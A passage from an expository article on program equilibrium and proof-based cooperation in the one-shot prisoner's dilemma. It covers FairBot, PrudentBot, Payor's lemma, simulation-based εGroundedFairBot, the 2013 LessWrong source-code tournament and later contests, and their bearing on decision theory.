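The general question is how long a proof S needs to show that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, under which the proof must have at least n^ε symbols for some ε above zero. As far as they know, it is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols exists. They studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on the open question.

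CUPOD against CIMCIC is one of the unresolved matches. Critch and colleagues ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects while CIMCIC cooperates. The other three outcomes remain possible, and which one occurs depends on whether proofs of this kind fit within the length limit.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both of PrudentBot's tests in S, each with a limit of k symbols. This version defects against CooperateBot, as it should. But DUPOC passes the DefectBot test only if there is a short proof that its own search against DefectBot fails. If such proofs fit within the limit, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copies. Otherwise it defects against both and loses most of its purpose.

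The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this by running its DefectBot test in PA+1. The natural counterpart here is to give that test a much larger limit, K, so that a proof can write out the opponent's entire search. This should work, at least against DUPOC. To cooperate, DUPOC has to prove within k symbols that PrudentBot's DefectBot test will succeed, and it can do this without assuming that S is consistent. If DUPOC defects against DefectBot, writing out its search proves this within K symbols. If DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, it has found a proof of something false, so S is inconsistent and has short proofs of everything, including the statement that PrudentBot is looking for.

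### How large the limit has to be

Nobody knows a specific k at which two FairBot_k's cooperate. The theorems by Critch and by Critch and colleagues state only that some threshold exists. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that their system has a threshold, but they don't calculate it.

Their degree-16 bound partly explains why a usable number is hard to get. The proof needs k to exceed at least (lg k)^16. Even if every constant in the argument were 1, k would stay above this value only from about k = 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. The real threshold could be far smaller, because the bound on the work needed to check proofs may be very loose. If that work grew linearly with proof length and the constants were small, the same argument would hold at modest values of k.

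Levine poses an open problem for mathematicians. If S proves □P → P in k symbols, how many symbols does it need to prove P? Levine writes that a polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the Löbian argument "from a possibility theorem into a ...". As a first step, Levine suggests taking a weak proof system and two specific programs, running the bounded search, and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate. Critch and colleagues had asked for a more ambitious result, a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. With it, Bárász and Herreshoff's Haskell program could report how long a search each agent needs, as well as what the agent does.

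Two DUPOCs could finish quickly even with a large k. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, and ask how much their code could differ before this stopped working. Duclaux and colleagues didn't test this. They consider the full search impractical to run, so they prove what the programs would do.

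## Robust cooperation without Löb's theorem

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on an artificial sentence, L, which has little to do with either program. Other programs cooperate just as robustly for reasons that are easier to follow. Some still search for proofs, but PA can prove the relevant statement without Löb's theorem. Another runs its opponent's code and uses random numbers to avoid an endless loop.

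### Proving "if I cooperate, you cooperate"

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays an exact copy of itself, both halves of this sentence are the same statement, so the proof takes one line. If proof length is limited, the limit only has to allow for that line, which contains the program's code a few times. By contrast, nobody knows a specific limit that is enough for two FairBot_k's to cooperate.

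A rewritten copy takes slightly more work. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B "the second program cooperates". The first looks for a proof of A → B and the second for a proof of B → A. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose A is true. The first program cooperates only if it finds a proof, and PA can check that proof and the program's response to it. So A is provable.
2. If A is provable, so is B → A, because a true statement follows from anything.
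3. The second program finds the proof of B → A and cooperates.

PA has now proved A → B, so the first program cooperates. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the second cooperates too. James Payor used the first step in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) to show that a program like CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot, which needs only a proof of A.

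Critch and colleagues show that CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, it cooperates, so its opponent does too if PA is sound. In particular, CIMCIC doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. Since a false premise implies anything, a proof that CIMCIC won't cooperate would also show that its cooperation implies DefectBot's. But finding that proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists.

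Without a length limit, CIMCIC's rule reduces to FairBot's, so the two cooperate with exactly the same agents. The premise "if I cooperate" only makes the proof simpler.

### Payor's lemma

Payor saw a weakness in the first step above, which requires that the program cooperate *only* when it finds a proof. If it might also cooperate for some reason that PA can't detect, PA can't prove A → □A, and the argument fails. Payor therefore preferred the premise □A. With this premise, the program looks for a proof of □A → B, or "if it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". That implication is FairBot's rule, so cooperation with FairBot follows immediately.

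Two separately written programs of this kind also cooperate. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate. If A is provable, so is □B → A. The second program searches for a proof of □B → A, so it then cooperates. This argument works inside PA, so PA proves □A → B. The first program searches for a proof of that statement, so it cooperates. A is therefore provable, and the second program cooperates too.

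When such a program plays its own copy, its rule becomes A ↔ □(□A → A). Payor's lemma covers this case and many others:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Under this assumption, PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Line 1 is provable, so any proof of x leads to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
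4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has proved line 4, so it can prove that line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's Lemma uses neither a self-referential sentence nor □φ → □□φ, one of the three facts about provability behind Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many in which Löb's theorem fails.

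Within PA, though, the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x by Löb's theorem. The lemma's assumption is then equivalent to □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem. The lemma is useful because one can design agents that satisfy its assumption directly.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses Payor's lemma to prove cooperation in groups. Suppose there are three agents, and let E be "all three cooperate". Each agent has its own proof system, which is PA or an extension of it, and □_E φ means that all three systems prove φ. An agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □_E(□_E E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, with E in place of x, all three cooperate.

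*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch 2023) describes □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, where x means that everyone in the group cooperates. A trustworthy group is one that will cooperate if it verifies that it will. Each member cooperates after verifying that the group is trustworthy.

Critch estimated that this approach is about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, because the argument takes about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. This estimate compares the lengths of written proofs, not running times. The 18 lines include the proof of Löb's theorem itself, so the saving would be smaller for a program that already had the theorem available as a rule. (The proofs given earlier for Löb's theorem and two FairBots have 16 lines in total.)

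Payor proposed a version for groups in which each member looks for a proof of "if it is provable that I cooperate, then all the others cooperate". This also works, but the proof deals with one member at a time, so it gets longer as the group grows.

### Whether these agents are safe without Löb's theorem

A commenter on Critch's group agent noticed that □_E E → E is also true if E has no proof. A member that could prove that E is unprovable would therefore cooperate, even with a DefectBot in the group. This can't happen if everyone uses PA, because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. That limitation follows from Löb's theorem, so these agents are safe partly because of the theorem, although they don't need it to cooperate.

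Members that use different systems may not be safe. Suppose one member uses PA+1, another uses PA, and the third is DefectBot. PA proves that E is false, and PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of E. The first member can therefore prove □_E E → E, so it cooperates while DefectBot defects.

Length limits create a similar danger, because a system can prove by brute force that E has no short proof. A program that searched far enough to find this proof would cooperate with a defector. Another commenter sketched a solution for two players. The program looks for a proof of at most i symbols that if its own cooperation has a proof of at most i + c symbols, its opponent will cooperate. The constant c allows for the extra symbols needed to show that the program responds to what it finds. If the search succeeds, the program's cooperation has a proof of at most i +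 c symbols, so the opponent cooperates. Nobody in that discussion worked out the details.

Payor had hoped to do something Löb's theorem couldn't, but conceded that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem", and used that mechanism to prove the theorem. A later note in the same post says that the new constructions may have better foundations after all, but doesn't fully explain why.

The main hope is that Payor's lemma will work better than Löb's theorem for reasoning with probabilities. Löb's theorem implies that PA can trust its proofs of x only if it already proves x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that probabilistic beliefs are different, because you can be confident that your estimate for x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic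 version only as a possibility.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program that simply runs its opponent and copies the result never finishes against its own copy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line:

```
εGroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise, return X(εGroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two copies play each other. Each program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts another simulation. The chance that the chain reaches at least n simulations is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.01, the chance of reaching 1,000 simulations is about 1 in 23,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

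The expected number of nested simulations behind one player's move is the sum of these chances:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

This is slightly less than 1/ε. It comes to 9 simulations for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so strictly speaking it can be exploited. DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε points against it. A smaller ε reduces what defectors gain but makes the agent slower.

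To see when two copies form an equilibrium, suppose an opponent's program cooperates with εGroundedFairBot with probability p. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. εGroundedFairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the payoff table used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. The opponent's average score is therefore

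1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is at most one half, no p does better than p = 1, which gives 2 points, so two copies form an equilibrium. Above one half, defecting scores higher. Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give more points for mutual cooperation, which raises the limit to two thirds.

The players don't need the same ε. One can even use the original copying program, with ε = 0, because the other player's random stops are enough to end the chain.

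The chain resembles a repeated game. The innermost program moves first, with no earlier move to respond to, and each program further out can respond only to the move before its own, so a program that copies that move is playing tit-for-tat. Oesterheld showed how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single round in the same way, as long as the strategies respond only to the opponent's latest move.

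### Which of these programs cooperate with each other

Two players might choose different kinds of robust program. In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld proved that FairBot, CIMCIC, εGroundedFairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, and that every pair of them forms an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

The proof that CIMCIC and εGroundedFairBot cooperate with each other is almost immediate. If CIMCIC cooperates, εGroundedFairBot cooperates whether it stops at once or runs CIMCIC. CIMCIC searches for a proof of this implication, finds one, and cooperates, so εGroundedFairBot does too.

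The argument that εGroundedFairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other does use Löb's theorem. If PA proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so εGroundedFairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates.

The original PrudentBot would defect against εGroundedFairBot, because εGroundedFairBot doesn't always defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with εGroundedFairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.99 would still defect against an εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.05, so cooperation depends on the values of θ and ε, which the two players may have chosen separately.

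The theorem also requires ε to be above zero and no higher than the equilibrium limit, which is one half with the payoffs used here. The proof-based programs have unlimited time to search. Their proofs in PA have to cover a program that uses random numbers, so Oesterheld gives that program a random string of bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are all 0, and a proof in PA can treat that case separately.

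### Running costs and range of partners

Oesterheld originally argued that simulation is more efficient than proof search, and Critch and colleagues replied that a proof search doesn't have to go in alphabetical order. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch went further and argued that proofs take much less computation than simulations, because an argument can refer to itself without causing an infinite regress.

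Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, also thought εGroundedFairBot was wasteful. The proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, while the number of simulations grows as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could skip most of the computation. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, it could determine that the answer is always C without running any simulations.

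Whether simulation or proof search takes less computation also depends on the opponent. The program that counts to a trillion trillion is easier to analyse than to run. A large neural network may be easy to run but almost impossible to prove anything about, which is one reason *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* favours simulation. εGroundedFairBot can cooperate with such a network, while FairBot with a length limit defects. But if the opponent is a theorem prover, εGroundedFairBot may have to run the opponent's entire search.

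εGroundedFairBot also responds more gradually to an unreliable opponent. If the opponent cooperates 95 per cent of the time, εGroundedFairBot cooperates slightly more often than that. FairBot defects every time, because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. The price is that εGroundedFairBot needs a source of random numbers and occasionally cooperates with a defector.

### Simulation with more players and in other games

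With three players, the obvious extension of εGroundedFairBot fails. Each program stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, so it starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. For any ε below one half, this average is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to grow. The process then finishes with probability only ε/(1 − ε), or about 1 per cent for ε = 0.01.

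Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by having each program choose its depth first. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its depth is how many come before the first one below ε. At depth zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs at smaller depths by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. Every simulation is shallower than the one that started it, so the process ends. Many of the simulations are identical, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

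If all the players can read the same random list, these programs can sustain any outcome, including randomised ones, that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. This is nearly the same range of outcomes as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but the programs don't need identical source code. The range is smaller if each player has a separate random list.

The paper's main example has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14, and those who don't defect get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get anything. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so full cooperation should be possible under Tennenholtz's theorem.

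Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout the simulations it appears in. The other two programs each detect this independently, with probability at most 3/4. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages 10.75 gold pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Either way, the first pirate gets more than by cooperating. With a shared random list, the other two would detect the defection at the same time and could punish it together.

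Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no other simulation-based design solves the pirates' problem without shared randomness, provided the programs can't punish a player by running forever. Their result covers all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it.

In some games, a program must simulate the same opponent more than once to make cooperation the opponent's best strategy. In one example, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. If the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, a second player who keeps everything with probability 1/4 averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the first program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, that average falls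 to about $1.69, and the second player does best by always returning $4.

Shared randomness isn't necessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Punishments then add up whether or not they happen together, and the new programs can sustain the same outcomes as in a repeated game. For games in general, nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness.

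## The 2013 LessWrong tournament with visible source code

In the summer of 2013, soon after the robust cooperation preprint appeared, LessWrong member Alex Mennen ran a tournament much like the one Howard had imagined 25 years earlier. Each program received its opponent's source code, and each pair played the prisoner's dilemma once. Mennen got 21 entries, and the winning program ignored its opponent's code and chose its move at random.

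### The rules

Entrants had to write a function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp in which programs are lists that other programs can easily take apart. The function received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each entry played every other entry but not a copy of itself. Programs could not open files, so one that needed its own source code had to use a quine. Nobody could work on more than one entry or copy another entrant's code, which ruled out a team of CliqueBots. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

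Real programs can crash or run out of time, so Mennen added a third outcome to the payoff table:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column gives no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row gives no valid answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that fails to answer gets the score it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent gets the score it would have got against a defector. Defecting therefore always scores one point more than failing, and making an opponent crash never gets you more points than its defection would. But one reader noticed before the deadline that a crash can still help you in the ranking, because if you defect, a rival that would also have defected gets 0 points instead of 1.

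Mennen's example of a valid entry ran the opponent against a program that always cooperates and copied the opponent's move. This program is level 1 of the PsTitTatBots, and several entrants submitted something similar.

### One run and a hundred reruns

According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs chose their moves at random without looking at the opponent's code. Sy's program defected 80 per cent of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

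Each pair played only one round, so luck mattered a great deal. Three people submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. On average, Sy's program would cooperate in four of its 20 matches, but it did so in only one. The chance of it cooperating at most once was about 7 per cent.

A commenter therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. These are the top seven and the CooperateBots:

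| Entrant | Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates with CooperateBots, otherwise stalls and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Mimic with a self-copying test, which in practice always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defects with probability 80% | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Mimic that tries to exploit other mimics | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | Long program with many special cases | 33 | 32.93 |
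| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defects with probability 50% | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defects with probability 50% | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 26, 28 | about 26.1 |

The two programs that defected half the time followed the same rule, yet their averages differ by 0.45, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one program was better than another. Quinn's lead of more than two points over Sy is much harder to attribute to chance.

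The reruns average out the programs' random choices, but they can't correct for which programs happened to enter. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) likewise calls it a mistake to generalise from the one field of entrants in the best-known tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s.

### How the leading programs got their points

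Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. Quinn hoped to exploit programs that, like Mennen's example, tested how an opponent treats CooperateBot. Quinn's program would cooperate in the test, so the other program would cooperate in the real match and get 0 points when Quinn's defected.

Quinn lost 3 points by cooperating with three CooperateBots, since defecting would have earned 3 points from each instead of 2. But Quinn got 3 points instead of 1 from each tester the trick worked on, so two such testers more than made up for the loss. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBots, which earns it the extra point from each but gives up the gain from testers.

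The CooperateBots provided 6 points of Quinn's average, and defecting against the other 17 opponents guaranteed another 17. The remaining 14 or so points mean that about seven of those 17 cooperated in a typical run.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice against anything other than CooperateBot would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 points. Quinn reasoned that such an opponent would discover the defection and defect too, so Quinn would get only 1 point anyway and might as well deprive the opponent of its point. The delay may have lost Quinn points in at least one match. HonoreDB's program timed out against Quinn's, but in the original run it cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone. Without the delay, it might have cooperated with Quinn's too, giving Quinn 3 points.

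The second-placed program in the reruns, written by Selbram, was meant to be much friendlier. It was a mimic, which simulates its opponent and copies the result, with an added check that the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. The check was supposed to catch CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't simulate their opponents in any meaningful way. Selbram had expected many more mimics and a lot of mutual cooperation among them, but the program defected in all 20 matches of the original run.

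Nobody had submitted DefectBot, so selbram's score is the best guide to how it would have done. Seven opponents cooperated with selbram's program in the original run. Another commenter checked them and found that five would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. Three of these were the CooperateBots. Another, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine", and would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code didn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

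A random program can outscore DefectBot against an opponent that simulates it once, because the simulation may cooperate and lead the opponent to cooperate while the real program defects. If a program cooperates with probability p and its opponent copies the result of a single simulation, the program averages 1 + p points, compared with 1 for DefectBot. Against an opponent whose move doesn't depend on the program, it scores p points less on average than DefectBot. Random cooperation therefore beats constant defection only if more than half the opponents are copiers.

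The reruns suggest that there were fewer copiers than that. Selbram's program hardly ever cooperated and averaged about 36 points, Sy's cooperated a fifth of the time and averaged 35, and the two that cooperated half the time averaged about 32. Their designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the random programs took the top three places by luck and would usually have scored higher by defecting more.

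### Why the entrants wrote these programs

Most of the discussion before the deadline was about mimics, and the main difficulty was that two of them would loop endlessly when they met. A LessWrong member called solipsist posted the design that Oesterheld published five years later as εGroundedFairBot, and worked out the limit of one half on its chance of cooperating outright. Nate Soares, who entered as So8res, posted a guide to mimics that stop after a fixed number of levels.

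The entrants who put in the most work then prepared for one another's programs. BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of its opponent's code during simulation and defected if the length changed, to catch mimics that pass simplified versions of themselves into a simulation. It mostly exploited simple testers instead. At least seven of the 21 programs didn't respond to their opponents at all. These were the three CooperateBots and four random programs, which included the top three finishers and one that its author had disguised.

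The CooperateBots were serious entries. One of their authors had read the discussion and guessed that the other programs would all cooperate with CooperateBot but not with each other. Another had simulated the tournament in Python, using the strategies people were describing, and CooperateBot did fairly well. That author also wanted to provide a baseline and didn't know enough Scheme to write the more complicated programs. The first author's guess was partly right. A CooperateBot gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates and nothing from the rest, so an average of 26 means that 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated.

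But public discussion was a poor guide to what people would submit. As someone pointed out afterwards, people who design programs to exploit others have little reason to say so. One entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs.

Several people also said they had kept their programs simple, or hadn't entered, because they didn't know Scheme, the tournament's language. One entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

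The prize also changed the entrants' incentives. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld cites Mennen's tournament as one that rewards rank rather than points. If only first place wins a prize, a program with unpredictable scores can be a better entry than one with a higher average. Entrants also gain by lowering their rivals' scores. Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score.

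Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments because players can't hurt an opponent at little loss to themselves. Mennen's time limit made it possible to do so, and Quinn took advantage of this with a nine-second delay.

### No known entry searched for proofs

Nobody who discussed the results described an entry that searched for proofs. Before the deadline, one reader had advised against writing one, because it would need a theorem prover that could prove things about both itself and the opponent's theorem prover. The reader suggested that LaVictoire hold a separate tournament using Bárász and Herreshoff's program for modal agents.

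Nshepperd's entry, a variation on PrudentBot that used simulation, came closest. Nshepperd had planned to include the DefectBot test but dropped it because exploiting CooperateBots would make the testers defect, then regretted this when three CooperateBots were entered. The omission made little difference, because a bug crashed the program whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. The program averaged 26.55 points.

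The tournament therefore provides no evidence for or against Löbian cooperation, which needs at least two programs that respond to proofs. A single working FairBot would have had no such partner. It would have got only 2 points from each CooperateBot and defected against the random programs. It might also have failed to cooperate with the mimics, even though the two designs are compatible in theory, because several mimics used timers to defect against slow opponents, and a FairBot could spend its full ten seconds searching for proofs.

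The results are more useful for the argument about whether to exploit CooperateBot. People did submit CooperateBots to a contest with a cash prize, and testers were common enough to be worth fooling. A program designed for only one of these groups would have missed points from the other.

Mennen was disappointed and didn't want to hold another tournament without first finding rules that made effective programs easier to write. One commenter proposed letting entrants attach proofs about their own programs, which the tournament software would check. Opponents could then rely on a proof without having to find it. But the commenter noted that for two programs to cooperate because of the proven statements, their authors might have to agree on the exact wording beforehand, which would bring back the problem with CliqueBot.

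### Later tournaments

Another LessWrong member ran a tournament in 2014 in which eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other before each move. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs shared first place after cooperating with one another throughout the final. All three simulated their opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

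*The Darwin Game* (2020) showed what can go wrong with looser versions of CliqueBot. In this contest, programs played a repeated bargaining game, could read their opponents' code, and multiplied according to their scores. Several entrants formed a clique whose programs cooperated if the first part of the opponent's code matched their own. The rest of the code could differ so that each member could add a strategy for the later rounds.

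An entrant called Multicore joined the clique to betray it. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found an obscure character that the clique's checker treated as the end of a line but Python did not. This allowed Multicore's program to pass the check while running different code. The concluding post of *The Darwin Game* reports that the program won the game. The original CliqueBot compares the entire text, so this trick would not work against it.

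Multicore also won a later tournament on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions. The programs were at most 240 characters of JavaScript, and each pair played between 1 and 100 rounds with access to each other's code. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reports that 42 of the 62 submissions remained after disqualifications. Multicore's program scored 85 points, just above the 84 each program would have scored if all had always cooperated. Tit-for-tat came tenth with 66, DefectBot came 26th with 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42.

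Multicore's program simulated its opponent's current move and the opponent's next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", it played tit-for-tat, and otherwise it defected. Like PrudentBot, it checked for opponents that would cooperate but would respond to defection by defecting. To avoid an endless loop, the program simulated the opponent playing against tit-for-tat instead of against its own code.

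Each person could submit three programs, and some of these were helpers that cooperated only with a chosen opponent. Four helpers supported Multicore, who hadn't arranged this, but the top five would have finished in the same order without any helpers. Filan, who came third, thought simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a clever program into the limits.

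Manifold later announced a sequel with a different rule for failures. A program that didn't answer would get 0 points and its opponent would get 3, whatever the opponent had played. Under Mennen's rules, making an opponent time out could only lower its score, but here it would pay as much as exploiting a CooperateBot. (In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the competing programs.)

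## What the results were taken to show about decision theory

Barasz, LaVictoire and the others did not design their agents mainly to win tournaments. Barasz and colleagues begin by asking whether rational agents can have a good reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. By the dominance argument they can't. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that they can. Howard's version of the argument runs roughly like this:

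1. Both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including that the other is rational.
2. Column is therefore very similar to Row and faces the same problem.
3. So whatever Row decides, Column will decide too, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum.
4. If Row defects, both get 1. If Row cooperates, both get 2.
5. So Row should cooperate.

Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in *Metamagical Themas*. Fourny (2017) describes a superrational player as one who considers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice.

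A defender of the dominance argument can agree that two rational players will do the same thing and still hold that both will defect. The dispute is over whether Row may reason as if choosing for both players.

Binmore objected to the assumption of similarity, arguing that a player has to cope with opponents who reason differently and should be able to exploit their mistakes. Otherwise, Binmore wrote, rational players risk resembling the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that they played correctly and would have won if their opponents had too. Binmore concluded that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational even for players who exchange Gödel numbers.

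### Proof in place of similarity

Löbian cooperation doesn't need the second and third steps of the argument. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof, from its opponent's code, that the opponent will cooperate with it. This doesn't require assuming that the opponent is rational or similar to FairBot. When Barasz and colleagues announced their preprint, LaVictoire described the result as superrationality in action, between agents that need not be "clones of each other". PrudentBot also meets Binmore's requirement that a rational player exploit bad play, at least against CooperateBot.

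But this doesn't vindicate the original argument. Two CUPODs both defect, even though they are identical, can read each other's code and can prove things about each other. Similarity and access to each other's code are therefore not enough for cooperation. The programs must also respond to a proof of cooperation by cooperating. Rapoport's argument was meant to persuade a rational player to cooperate, whereas the FairBot theorem is about players already programmed with a suitable rule.

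### The link to Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what you would expect to get if you learned that you had taken it, so it recommends taking only the closed box.

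The prisoner's dilemma used here has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A player gets 1 point for defecting, which is like taking the extra $1,000, plus 2 points if the opponent cooperates, which is like getting the million. An opponent that reads the player's code and cooperates only if it predicts that the player will cooperate corresponds to Newcomb's predictor. Barasz and colleagues point out the analogy and write that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work.

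FairBot is an unusually demanding predictor, though. The agent with the formula ¬□⊥ always cooperates, but FairBot defects against it because PA can't prove that it will cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, this corresponds to an agent that always takes only the closed box and finds it empty.

### What would happen if I did this?

To choose between actions, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each of them. This is hard to define for a program that always does the same thing in a given situation. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that such a program will take exactly one action, so every alternative involves the program doing something it doesn't do. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also by Soares and Fallenstein, calls these logically impossible alternatives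 "counterpossibles".

Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Causal reasoning holds the copy's action fixed while varying the program's own, so it recommends defection even though the two can't act differently from each other. A better account would vary both actions together, but would then have to define what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and one that does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time.

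Barasz and colleagues thought provability could provide "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". Provability deals well with the opponent written in another language, because PA can prove that two differently written programs follow the same rule. It does less for the 98 per cent opponent, against which FairBot defects. FairBot also never considers what would happen if it acted differently. PrudentBot comes closer to doing so, but only by checking how the opponent treats a different program, DefectBot. Soares and Fallenstein presented the approach as a promising start on the problem of counterfactuals, not as a solution.

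Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Their setup assumes that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited proof searches might need impossibly long computations. They saw no direct implications for people, whose sometimes impressive ability to read each other has very little in common with what modal agents do. They said they had shown that a better decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

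### A causal decision theorist can submit FairBot too

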